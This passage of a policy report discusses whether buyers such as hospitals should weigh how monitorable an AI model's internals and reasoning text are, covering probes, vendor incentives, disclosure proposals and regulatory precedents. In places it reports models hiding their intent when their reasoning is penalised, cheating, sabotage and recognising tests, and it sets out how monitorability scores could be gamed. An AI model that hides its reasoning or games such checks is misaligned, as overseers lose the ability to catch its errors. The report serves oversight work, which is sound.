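| Activations from a replay with all the text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Activations from a replay with a notice that it was a replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Activations from a reworded replay | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Only the probabilities of the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

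Across the tests, monitors trained on the original run beat the best replay by at most 0.014. Their advantage was often larger when rewording the question changed whether the hint had made a difference. In those cases, the AUC of the answer probabilities fell by up to 0.275.

A buyer may still need the weights, because all the replays ran on the same model and a monitor needed that model's activations. The last row of the table is more useful to a customer of a closed model. A vendor could return the probabilities of the possible answers without revealing any activations, and in this test those probabilities gave a monitor most of the information it needed. But the models gave one-word answers with their reasoning turned off, so the method may work less well for a long medical note or an agent's plan.

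Another substitute is a second model that reads the text. This method outperformed the best probe in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, but it did worse than the probes in Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage tests, where the second model saw only the agents' actions. Substitutes work better for problems that are visible in the text than for plans that an agent doesn't write down.

### Is this a preference for open weights?

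Giving every closed model a score of zero for monitorability would amount to a preference for open weights. A fairer comparison credits each model for the errors that the hospital's monitor catches when it has the same evidence it will have in use.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between a closed model and an open-weight one. The closed model gets 30 of 1,000 orders wrong, and a monitor that reads only its answers catches 40% of the errors, so 18 get through. The open-weight model gets 40 wrong, but a monitor that also reads its reasoning text and activations catches half of them, so 20 get through. The hospital should choose the closed model. If the second monitor caught 60%, only 16 errors would get through, and the open-weight model would be the better choice as long as hosting and review did not cost too much.

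Open weights should count only slightly in a model's favor for ordinary errors, because activations add little there. They should count more for agents with wide permissions, where the full reasoning text is more useful. A closed vendor could remove much of this advantage by giving customers the full text, or by running the customers' probes and letting them check the results. If the same number of errors would get through with either model and the total costs are similar, the hospital should choose the open one, because it can keep the version it tested and repeat the tests without the vendor's permission.

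## How vendors would respond if buyers asked for monitorability

A hospital can only choose among the models that vendors sell. If many buyers compared models on internal monitorability, vendors might compete to build models whose internals are easier to monitor, as they already compete on price and capability. But vendors would have to earn more from monitorability than it costs them, which mostly isn't the case at present.

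### What vendors gain from models that are hard to read

The most obvious gain is reduced computation. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computing power. He also describes Prefix Sliding, which keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards much of the text in between. Many business customers complain about the cost of advanced models, so buyers are already pushing vendors towards cheaper designs, some of which leave less reasoning to read. Buyers who want more capable models unintentionally add to this pressure, since OpenAI found that better pretraining also increases what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

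Rivals can use published reasoning text for distillation, which gives vendors a reason to hide it. OpenAI hid the reasoning text of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from customers. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI did this mainly to protect the text from pressure to train it to look good, and secondarily to prevent distillation. Vendors also keep architecture details secret, because rivals could use them to learn how a model achieved its performance.

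Vendors have some reason to keep their models readable. OpenAI uses reasoning text to monitor its own agents, so an unreadable model would cause it problems even if no customer cared. But the company mainly needs to catch cheating and sabotage, and has much less reason to care whether a hospital can catch wrong doses.

### A market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, describes markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers of used cars, for instance, offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find it too low and withdraw, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less. In the extreme case nobody sells a good car, although many buyers would have paid enough for one.

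Buyers of AI models have a similar problem, except that vendors choose the quality of what they sell. Suppose that making a model more monitorable costs the vendor an extra $20,000 a year per hospital and saves each hospital $50,000 in harm. Both would gain if the hospital paid an extra $35,000. But the hospital can't tell which models are more monitorable. If it thinks half of them are, it will pay at most $25,000 extra for any model that is claimed to be. An honest vendor then keeps $5,000 after costs, while one that lies keeps all $25,000. As more vendors stop supplying monitorability, hospitals offer less for it. Once fewer than 40% supply it, the extra payment no longer covers the cost, and the rest have reason to stop too.

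A test can fix this if it is accurate enough. Let P be the extra payment for a model that passes, k the vendor's cost of making a model more monitorable, t the chance that such a model passes and f the chance that any other model passes. The vendor gains by supplying monitorability if

P(t − f) > k.

Even if hospitals paid the full $50,000, t − f would have to be above 0.4. A test that passes 90% of the more monitorable models and 30% of the others would meet that threshold, with a difference of 0.6. If vendors learned to game the test so that 60% of the others passed, the difference would fall to 0.3. It would then no longer pay to supply a more monitorable model, even though such models would still pass more often.

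Reputation can also help, because AI vendors sell to the same customers for years. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that OpenAI attracted heavy scrutiny when it reported Astra's reduced monitorability. But OpenAI released the model anyway, and they conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough. Vendors may also respond to such scrutiny by reporting less. Buyers could treat a missing test result as a bad sign, but only if they know which tests the vendor could have run.

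### What vendors say they support

In public, people at the largest AI companies already support much of the criterion. The 2025 joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, writing in a personal capacity. It asks developers to do three things:

- develop standard tests of monitorability;
- publish the results, methods and limitations in their models' safety reports;
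- use the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. It might also accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning directly made the model much better aligned. Constantin notes that the EU's code of practice makes the requested reporting a formal filing.

The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks more directly for the industry, recommends in its January 2026 brief that monitorability be "a key metric in development and deployment decisions". For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. All else equal, the Forum also prefers architectures that need written text for long reasoning, at least until other methods reveal as much as that text does. But it says other considerations may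 override these recommendations, so a member could follow the brief and still release a model whose reasoning is much harder to read.

Neither document asks vendors to show customers the reasoning text. The Forum declines to recommend publishing it, because developers might then feel pressure to "sanitize" it. The joint paper takes no position, partly for the same reason. This argument suits companies that want to keep the text from rivals, but it is also plausible, because customer complaints about ugly reasoning would give a vendor reason to train it away. Vendors could avoid most of that pressure by giving the text only to auditors, or to a customer's monitoring software under a contract that forbids publication.

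During the dispute over Astra's architecture, Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quoted Pachocki as writing, "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting." The worry makes sense if rivals are more likely to give up readable reasoning when they believe OpenAI has done so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, replied that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

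Delaney and colleagues call this a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models readable, but each fears losing business to a rival that doesn't. Pachocki, the chief scientist of a leading vendor, calls in his essay for "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. His call for mandates suggests that demand from buyers is unlikely to be enough on its own.

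Vendors already disclose some of what the joint paper asked for. Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, chose five things that developers should report:

1. whether qualified outsiders can read the reasoning text and check relevant details of the architecture;
2. how easily a person can follow the text;
3. how faithful the text is;
4. what share of harmful behaviour evades the monitor;
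5. how much better a monitor does with the text than with actions alone.

They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. At least one company had reported each item, but none had reported all five. Most of the results came from private tests that outsiders would struggle to repeat, and the companies were hard to compare because they used different methods. A hospital would learn most from the last two items, if vendors reported them for ordinary errors too.

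### Redwood's disclosure proposal

A week after Astra's release, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research made a more detailed proposal. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies for three kinds of disclosure.

Vendors would regularly publish the approximate opaque serial depth of their most advanced models and have an outside evaluator verify the figures. The figures would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, so that outsiders could learn about a new design before it became a product. Interviews with employees could be enough for the evaluator to verify the figures without seeing the architecture, as long as staff could report false statements to the evaluator.

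Companies would also share their evidence about how monitorability varies with architecture and training, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public, leaving out trade secrets where necessary.

Finally, each company would publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning. The policy would cover how the company identifies these designs, what evidence would show that such a design is still monitorable, and how the company plans to trade performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants companies to disclose how much they invest in these designs, for example as a rough share of their research computing.

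Redwood proposes that companies make their depth figures comparable by publishing their method, applying it to open-weight models as well, and reporting their own model's depth as a multiple of an open model's. If a company reported twice the depth of Gemma 3 27B at 131,072 tokens, for instance, readers would know that its model's limit was about 23,000 steps without learning anything else about the design. Outsiders could not check Pachocki's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's in this way. When the news site Transformer asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred it to his post, according to Hashim.

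The proposal would reduce the lemons problem for architecture. A hospital might find the policy on trade-offs more useful than the depth figures, because if it expects to use a vendor's models for ten years, it could see from the policy whether later versions are likely to stay readable. Verification by interview is the weak point, since it depends on employees knowing about the relevant models and being willing to talk.

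### How vendors could game the criterion

Once a score affects sales, vendors will want to raise it whether or not their models become easier to monitor. The most damaging way to do this is to train reasoning text to look good. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and made it hide its intent. Google's small run during work on Gemini 4 Argon had a similar result. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong pressure directly on reasoning text, but customers cannot check whether a vendor does so.

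Anwar and colleagues distinguish three ways in which monitoring reasoning text can fail: the text may omit necessary information, it may be too hard to follow, or the monitor may misread clear text. Training a model to make its reasoning text look good makes the text easier to follow but can remove information. Tests in which a language model rates the text are especially easy to game this way. Emmons and colleagues published a prompt that lets any capable model score legibility and coverage cheaply, but a vendor can use the same prompt to train its model to score well.

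A vendor can also choose favourable tests without changing its model. Suppose a monitor really catches 60% of a model's errors, and the vendor runs ten tests with 50 errors each. By chance, the best of the ten results will average about 71%. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of evaluation to developers, partly to make gaming harder, since nobody can train for a test that isn't fixed. But this also lets a vendor pick the test that makes its model look best.

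A vendor can report on one version of a model and ship another without committing fraud. For example, it may publish results for a model that reasons at length, then make shorter reasoning the default to save money. A buyer can guard against this by testing the same service and settings that it will use. If the model is open-weight, the buyer can compare the file's hash with the one in the test report.

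Measures differ in how well they resist these tactics:

| Measure | How a vendor could improve the result without making errors easier to catch | Resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legibility or coverage, rated by a language model | Train the text to please the rater | Low |
| CoT controllability | Train the model to ignore instructions about its reasoning text | Low |
| No-CoT capability | Train the model to do badly when it can't write | Moderate, if testers first fine-tune the model to do its best |
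| Opaque serial depth | Count unreadable steps as readable | High, if an outsider checks the count |
| Errors that get past a monitor, on the buyer's private cases | Teach the model to recognise tests | High, if the cases resemble real work |

Opaque serial depth is hard to game because it follows from the model's design, so further training can't improve it. The buyer's own test is also hard to game, because only the buyer knows the right answers. Polishing the text doesn't improve the result if the monitor still misses the wrong doses. A vendor could legitimately improve its result by using a method like Anwar and colleagues' to put more information into the text.

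Even on private cases, a monitor's catch rate can rise because the model makes more errors. Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 1,000 orders and the monitor catches 16, or 40%. If the model starts making 20 additional, obvious errors and the monitor catches all of them, the catch rate rises to 60%, but 24 errors still get through and staff have more work.

### Who has enough buying power

How much bargaining power buyers need depends on what they ask for. A vendor could send reasoning text to a hospital's monitor, run the hospital's probe on its own servers, or keep selling an older, more readable model, all without redesigning its newest one. A large hospital group or bank could plausibly negotiate for these, but an ordinary hospital might have to join a purchasing group to get them.

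Changing the design of a vendor's main model is much harder. Suppose the model costs the vendor $4 billion a year to run, and a less readable design would cut this by half, the low end of the savings that Kahn mentions. If the vendor earns $100,000 a year in profit from each hospital, 20,000 hospitals would have to be ready to leave to offset the savings, about three times the number in the United States. Banks and power companies could join them, but all these buyers would have to want roughly the same thing.

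A government can act for all of these buyers at once by setting a minimum standard for every vendor in its market, so that no vendor loses sales there to a rival whose model is harder to monitor. Delaney and colleagues argue that the right form of coordination depends on the size of the monitorability tax. A voluntary agreement might survive a small tax, but a large one would probably require laws or international agreements. In either case, they want governments to start developing ways to verify compliance, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* makes a similar recommendation for minimum monitorability standards.

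Governments can also test models before release, as UK AISI does, which ordinary buyers cannot do. But UK AISI's testing did not prevent the decline that Taylor and colleagues found, so testing by a public body is not enough unless vendors face consequences for poor results.

Insurers could add to the pressure on vendors. An insurer that covers hospitals against harm from AI errors pays for many of the mistakes that monitors miss, so it could charge less when a hospital uses a model whose errors are easier to catch. To set that discount, it would need claims data showing that such hospitals have smaller losses. Until then, it would do better to base prices on each hospital's own record of errors.

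## What existing rules make buyers and suppliers show

None of the main rules for AI, banking, medicine, credit, aviation or gambling sets a minimum for internal monitorability. But they all require someone to prove something about a product that its users cannot easily check, so a buyer or regulator who wants monitorability can borrow from them. Some require evidence of how the product arrives at its results, while others require only evidence of how well it performs.

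### The US government's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges many of the contracts through which US federal agencies buy goods and services. Its clause on language models took effect on 19 October 2026, as Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agent or a similar product that handles government data. GSA issued the clause before formal rulemaking, so the terms may still change.

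Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, goes through the clause paragraph by paragraph. Four of the supplier's duties bear on monitoring:

- It has to report a change that makes the model perform worse or weakens its guardrails within seven days of identifying the change. The report has to cover the purpose of the change, how the supplier evaluated it and what harm it found.
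- Before replacing a model, it has to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- It has to make its best efforts to provide tools with which the agency can run its own automated tests on the system its staff actually use.
- For agents, it has to supply a summary of the recorded intermediate actions, the choice of models and the sources retrieved.

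The right to test is the most useful of these for monitorability. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government may assess bias, truthfulness, safety "and other factors determined by the Government", so an agency could add its own monitorability test. But it would be testing the system as users see it. If the vendor hides the reasoning text, the agency can measure how well a monitor works on answers and actions, but not how much seeing the reasoning would help.

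The summaries of agents' actions don't fill this gap, because they are evidence from outside the model. The clause describes them as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The duty to report changes probably leaves a gap too. If a new version is just as accurate and keeps its guardrails but writes half as much reasoning, a monitor may catch fewer problems, yet the supplier would have no obvious duty to report the change.

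Whether the 15 days for a minor version are enough depends on how many labelled cases the agency already has. Suppose a federal hospital starts labelling drug orders only when the new version arrives, and its pharmacists can label 100 a day. After 15 days they have 1,500 orders. If the model gets 4% of them wrong, that is 60 errors, enough to measure a catch rate of 60% only to within about 12 percentage points. The hospital could easily miss a fall from 60% to 50%. A hospital that already had a large private set of labelled orders could run the test on the first day.

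An agency that buys through an intermediary may get less time. When another company controls the model, the supplier only has to pass on the model's retirement notice within five business days and make its best efforts to arrange access to the successor.

A dissatisfied agency can suspend use of the model at any time. It can also end the contract for cause, in which case the supplier pays up to 25% of the value of the affected order towards the cost of removing the system.

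The drafting history also shows why a monitorability requirement needs a defined test. The clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who does not know exactly what that means and wants requirements that contractors can understand. A duty to supply a "monitorable" model, with no defined test, would be unclear in the same way. Officials could use it to reject almost any vendor, and an honest vendor could not tell whether it complied.

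Suppliers also resisted disclosing how their models work. The June draft expressly protected them from having to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets, as Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The first draft, in March, had no such protection.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for AI systems with high-risk uses. These include many medical devices, safety components in the electricity supply and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the law applies to hospitals, power companies and banks.

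Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include its accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, describe features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and stop it.

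Article 14 is the closest current law comes to a general duty of monitorability, but it doesn't specify what evidence overseers should use. A pharmacist who sees the patient's weight beside every proposed dose can spot an anomaly without access to the model's internals. A provider could therefore comply with a completely opaque model, as long as people can check its outputs. Where they can't, the article could support a demand for internal evidence, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and prescribes no test.

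For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance and keeps technical documentation for the authorities. For medical devices, an independent body usually checks compliance. A provider that cannot show compliance is not allowed to sell the system in the EU, and authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were late. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Until those dates, a hospital or bank may be unable to rely on these duties to get information from a vendor.

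### What developers report to the AI Office

The AI Act also covers general-purpose models, whatever their buyers use them for. Developers of the most capable ones have to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Developers that don't sign it, such as Meta, have to show compliance in another way.

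Under the code, a developer sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Among other things, the report has to describe any information relevant to how well safety measures work. The code's example is a model whose chain of thought has become harder for people to read. The code also lists transparency into a model's chain of thought among the emerging safety measures that a developer may adopt. Constantin describes the code as turning the 2025 joint paper's request for monitorability reports into a filing to the AI Office. That is right about the recipient, but the duty is less exact than this description suggests.

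So a developer has to mention a notable loss of legibility, but it doesn't have to run a particular test, report a score or stay above a minimum. A one-paragraph description could be enough, and two developers could describe similar changes in ways that can't be compared. Legibility is also only one part of monitorability.

The code also asks developers to give enough outside evaluators free access to the model and, where available, its chains of thought, so that they can look for risks after release. A hospital receives neither the report nor this access. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The fines are for breaking the Act, and a low monitorability score would not by itself lead to one.

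### Model risk in banks

Banks have had to deal with vendors' opaque models for much longer. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance, SR 11-7, telling banks to check that a model's design was sound, compare its results with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. The regulators also told banks to ask vendors for evidence of how a product was designed and tested.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it. The law firm Orrick lists the other documents that the regulators withdrew at the same time, including examination guidance on credit-scoring models from 1997, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance keeps the basic checks:

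1. The bank assesses the model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and data. If checking the theory is impractical, it can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.
2. It compares the model's outputs with real outcomes.
3. It monitors whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

A bank can therefore use evidence about the mechanism in the first check, but it still needs evidence about performance. The checks should be as thorough as the bank's reliance on the model and its use of the model require. The people who carry them out need expertise, independence and enough influence in the bank to get things changed.

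The guidance applies even if a vendor withholds its code, data or methods. The bank is still expected to understand how the vendor designed the model and what data it used to develop it, test whether the model suits its purpose, and keep comparing the model's results with actual outcomes. If the model falls short, the bank can adjust it, limit its use or replace it.

Two features make SR 26-2 much weaker as a rule for AI. First, the regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. Second, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical model that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads them, although the language model is harder to check. The footnote leaves the bank to work out suitable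 controls from its general risk management. According to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), in July the regulators were planning to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

Canada's Guideline E-23, by contrast, includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and makes no exception for generative AI. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. It also covers models from vendors, and it requires banks to consider how explainable a model is when they assess its risk. E-23 doesn't prescribe an explainability test, so two banks could reach different conclusions about the same model. Canada's banking supervisor can press a bank to correct weaknesses in how it manages such risks.

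### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law goes further than bank guidance into how a decision was made, because it covers each individual decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application has to give the applicant the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons have to describe the factors the lender actually considered, so it isn't enough to say that her score was too low.

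For a scorecard, in which each factor earns points, the regulation's official commentary describes how to find these reasons. The lender may compare the applicant's points with the average of people who only just passed, or with the average of all applicants. Here is an invented example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
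| Income | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The applicant lost the most points on her debts (20) when compared with applicants who just passed, but on income (30) when compared with all applicants. The commentary allows both methods, so even a model simple enough to print on one page has no single main reason for its decision. An inspector who knows which method the lender used can still repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

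A language model has no table of points. It can write a plausible reason for each refusal, but the law requires the factors that actually counted, so here the faithfulness of the reasoning matters in itself. A lender could test some of the reasons by changing one fact at a time, such as the applicant's income, and seeing whether the decision changes. But the result can depend on the order and size of the changes, and there is no standard procedure. A lender that cannot give accurate reasons should not use the model for this decision. If it does, applicants can sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each.

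### Software that advises doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but US law exempts some software that gives recommendations to doctors and other health professionals. To qualify, the software must use patient information to support a professional's decisions, and it may not analyse medical images or certain other signals. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

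The FDA's guidance recommends a plain-language description of the program's logic and the data behind it, along with the patient information it used and any important information that was missing. A dosing program could show a child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the guideline it followed, all of which a pharmacist can check in a minute. It would also show whether it had to assume the weight.

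This tests whether the user can check the result, not how the software computed it. A language model could arguably pass by giving a rationale that played no part in its computation, if the pharmacist could verify that rationale from the patient's record and the guideline. That is reasonable for her purposes, because a correct justification makes the dose safe however the model arrived at it. The test works less well if she has only seconds to decide, or if checking the rationale takes as long as working out the dose herself.

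Software that fails the test is subject to regulation as a medical device rather than banned. Its maker may have to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective, often by comparing it with a device already on the market. So the maker of an opaque product has to supply more evidence of performance instead of an explanation.

That exchange works only if somebody keeps measuring performance. In the review cited by Konrad and colleagues, the documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices described a study to do so. Some makers may have run studies that the documents don't mention, but a hospital that buys one of the other 630 devices has little public evidence that anyone is checking whether it still works, so the hospital is left to do its own monitoring.

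### Code coverage in aircraft

Aviation requires the strictest evidence about how a system works. DO-178C, a standard that aviation authorities accept as a way to show that aircraft software is safe, requires developers to measure structural coverage, the share of the program that their tests exercise. The requirement gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

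Suppose a program lets the pilot reverse the engines' thrust only if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and either the left or the right wheels are turning. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Left wheels turning | Right wheels turning | Reverse thrust allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
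| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, and the result changes. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the right wheels. A decision with ten separate conditions usually needs at least 11 tests, although there are 1,024 combinations.

Full coverage proves that the tests did not skip any part of the program. The software could still be incorrect, since the requirement itself could be wrong. If the tests did skip some code, the developer has to add a test, correct the requirements, remove the code or justify leaving it in. Without evidence of coverage or an accepted alternative, the authority will not approve the software for use in an aircraft.

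The same measurement would be nearly useless for a language model. The program that runs a model is short and performs the same multiplications for every input, so processing a single drug order could run almost all of its code. What the model has learned is stored in its billions of parameters, so running every line of code does not test whether the model will give the right dose for a child.

### Gambling and voting machines

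Gambling regulators inspect source code because the maker of a slot machine has a reason to cheat. Nevada requires manufacturers to submit the source code written for a game along with the finished program, so the state's laboratory can check that the two match. The laboratory also checks performance. A machine must have a theoretical return of at least 75% of all bets, and its random choices must pass statistical tests. A manufacturer cannot offer a game for play in the state until regulators approve it.

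Some kinds of cheating would be hard to catch from performance alone. In video poker, a royal flush pays the top prize and comes up about once in 40,000 hands with good play. If a manufacturer programmed a machine never to deal one, an inspector would have to play about 120,000 hands without seeing one to be 95% confident that something was wrong. If she could read the source code, she might find the line responsible in an afternoon. Buyers of AI face the same difficulty with rare disasters, but a model's parameters contain no such line to read.

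Voting machines go through a similar inspection. Under the US federal guidelines, an accredited laboratory reviews the source code, builds the program from that code and records the program's cryptographic hash. Election officials can then use the hash to confirm that their machines run the same version. Federal certification is voluntary, but many states require it or use parts of it, and a machine that fails cannot be sold for elections in those states.

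The current federal guidelines also require software independence, so an undetected fault in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the election result. In practice, this usually means paper ballots that officials can count by hand. The requirement is meant to keep an election from depending on inspectors having found every fault in the machine, even when they have the full source code and can repeat the inspection.

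### How the rules compare

| Rule | What someone has to show, and to whom | Mechanism or performance | If they cannot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSA clause | The supplier shows the agency harmful changes, new versions and agents' recorded actions | Mostly performance | The agency can suspend or end use |
| EU AI Act | The provider shows authorities or an independent body that people can interpret and oversee the system | Either | No lawful sale, and possible fines |
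| EU code of practice | The developer tells the AI Office about changes such as less readable reasoning | Mechanism, with no set test | Further questions, and fines if it breaks the Act |
| SR 26-2 | The bank shows its own independent reviewers that the model is sound and works | Both | The bank adjusts, limits or replaces the model |
| Canada's E-23 | The bank shows its supervisor that it manages the model's risks | Both | The supervisor can require corrections |
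| Credit refusals | The lender gives the applicant its actual reasons | Mechanism | Lawsuits and damages |
| FDA's test for advice to doctors | The maker gives the doctor a basis she can review | Basis of the result | Regulation as a medical device |
| DO-178C | The developer shows the aviation authority that tests exercised the code | Mechanism, alongside tests of function | No approval |
| Gambling machines | The manufacturer gives the regulator source code and evidence of payouts | Both | No approval |
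| Voting machines | The manufacturer gives a test laboratory source code and a working system | Both | No certification |

Konrad and colleagues also compare existing rules and find that each covers only part of what they consider necessary. Some focus on approval and review, others on giving reasons and allowing appeals, and others on monitoring and incident reports. In the table, regulators ask for the most detailed evidence about how a program works when people wrote it and others can read it. When nobody can read the mechanism in this way, as with many medical AI devices, regulators mainly ask for results, much as societies license surgeons without examining how their brains work.

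### Whether monitorability scores are ready for inspection

Qualified inspectors who measure coverage of the same code with the same tests should get the same figure. An inspector could also repeat a monitorability test exactly if she had the model's weights, the test cases, the monitor and all the settings. This is already possible for open-weight models.

There is no agreement on which cases, monitor and settings to use, and these choices can decide the result. Changing the amount of text used to train Carmichael's probes was enough to change a model's result, as was changing which of DeepSeek's coding runs counted as cheating. Two qualified inspectors could therefore make different but reasonable choices, and one could pass a model that the other fails.

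A gap in test coverage also identifies code that no test has run, so engineers know what it means and how to fix it. A low monitorability score, however, could mean that the model keeps the relevant information out of its text, that the monitor is weak, or that the labels are wrong. No one has established what score is good enough for a hospital, or whether models with better scores have more of their errors caught in use.

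Monitorability scores are therefore less mature than source-code inspection and coverage testing. Opaque serial depth comes closest, because two engineers using the same model design and the same rule for what counts as readable text should calculate the same limit. However, it rarely helps a hospital choose between two ordinary models.

### The precedent that fits best

Bank model risk guidance fits the criterion better than the other rules. It treats interpretability as one kind of evidence among several, and current monitorability tests justify about that much weight. A bank has to judge a model for a particular use and keep checking it afterwards, even if the vendor keeps its methods secret. A hospital could similarly measure a monitor's catch rate on the hospital's own drug orders and use it as one part of validating a model, alongside the error rate.

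The fit is imperfect. The US guidance leaves out generative AI and relies on the bank comparing outputs with outcomes, which doesn't work for refused loans. Large banks also have specialist teams to validate models, whereas a hospital may have nobody. The US exclusion is understandable, since a detailed rule for language models could be out of date within a year, but the three basic checks don't depend on the type of model. Canada's decision to apply its guideline to AI suggests that the checks can be extended.

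The FDA's test helps to decide when the criterion should matter, which is mainly when the pharmacist can't independently check a recommendation in time.

The GSA clause has the most practical contract terms because it combines notice of a change with access to the new version and a right to test it. To cover internal monitorability, a buyer would need to add two requirements. The vendor would have to report changes that make the model's reasoning text shorter or less informative, even if accuracy stays the same, and the test version would have to return the reasoning text or probe scores that the buyer's monitor will use.

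## Ways to write the criterion, with a worked choice

An organisation that has measured how many of each model's errors a monitor catches still has to decide how much the result should count. It can write the criterion in five ways:

| Form | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Vendors have to publish their measurements of monitorability |
| Tie-breaker | The buyer picks the more monitorable of two models that perform about equally well |
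| Weight | Monitorability counts towards a total score, so it can outweigh a difference in performance |
| Floor | The buyer rejects any model below a minimum catch rate |
| Conditional floor | The minimum applies only to uses where nobody can check the outputs in time |

### Disclosure and tie-breaking

It makes sense to start with disclosure, because the other four forms all need measurements. Davies and Bearman argue that disclosure would be a small burden on developers, who already publish safety reports, and would constrain their reporting without restricting what they build. The industry accepts the idea in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers run standard evaluations once these exist and report the results in their model cards, though only "as appropriate".

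The main objection is that a vendor can publish a bad result and sell the model anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra. Published figures can also be hard to use. In Davies and Bearman's audit, the only item that all three developers reported in full was how much reasoning text improves monitoring, and they measured it with different tasks and metrics. A vendor may also run a different monitor in its product from the one it tested, so Davies and Bearman want vendors to disclose any important differences. Buyers would also need the number of errors in each test, since a catch rate of 80% could mean catching 4 errors out of 5 or 400 out of 500.

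If monitorability is used only to break ties between models that perform equally well, even a poor measure of it can do little damage. A workable rule is to call it a tie when chance could easily explain the difference in error rates on the buyer's own test. For example, two models that make 70 and 80 errors in 10,000 cases would be tied, but two that make 40 and 80 would not, because chance could hardly explain that difference.

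The drawback is that a tie-breaker has no effect when one model is clearly more accurate, even if fewer errors would get past a monitor with the less accurate model.

### Weights and floors

A weight lets a buyer trade accuracy against monitorability, much as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends to developers, but the weight is hard to choose. If a purchasing team picks 20% because it sounds reasonable, the result may depend more on the scoring system than on the models.

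The best solution is to express everything as an expected cost. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) similarly argues that when several monitors have a perfect AUC, that score gives no basis for choosing between them, and they should be compared by their expected cost in a stated use. But some harms, such as a city losing power for a week, are hard to price.

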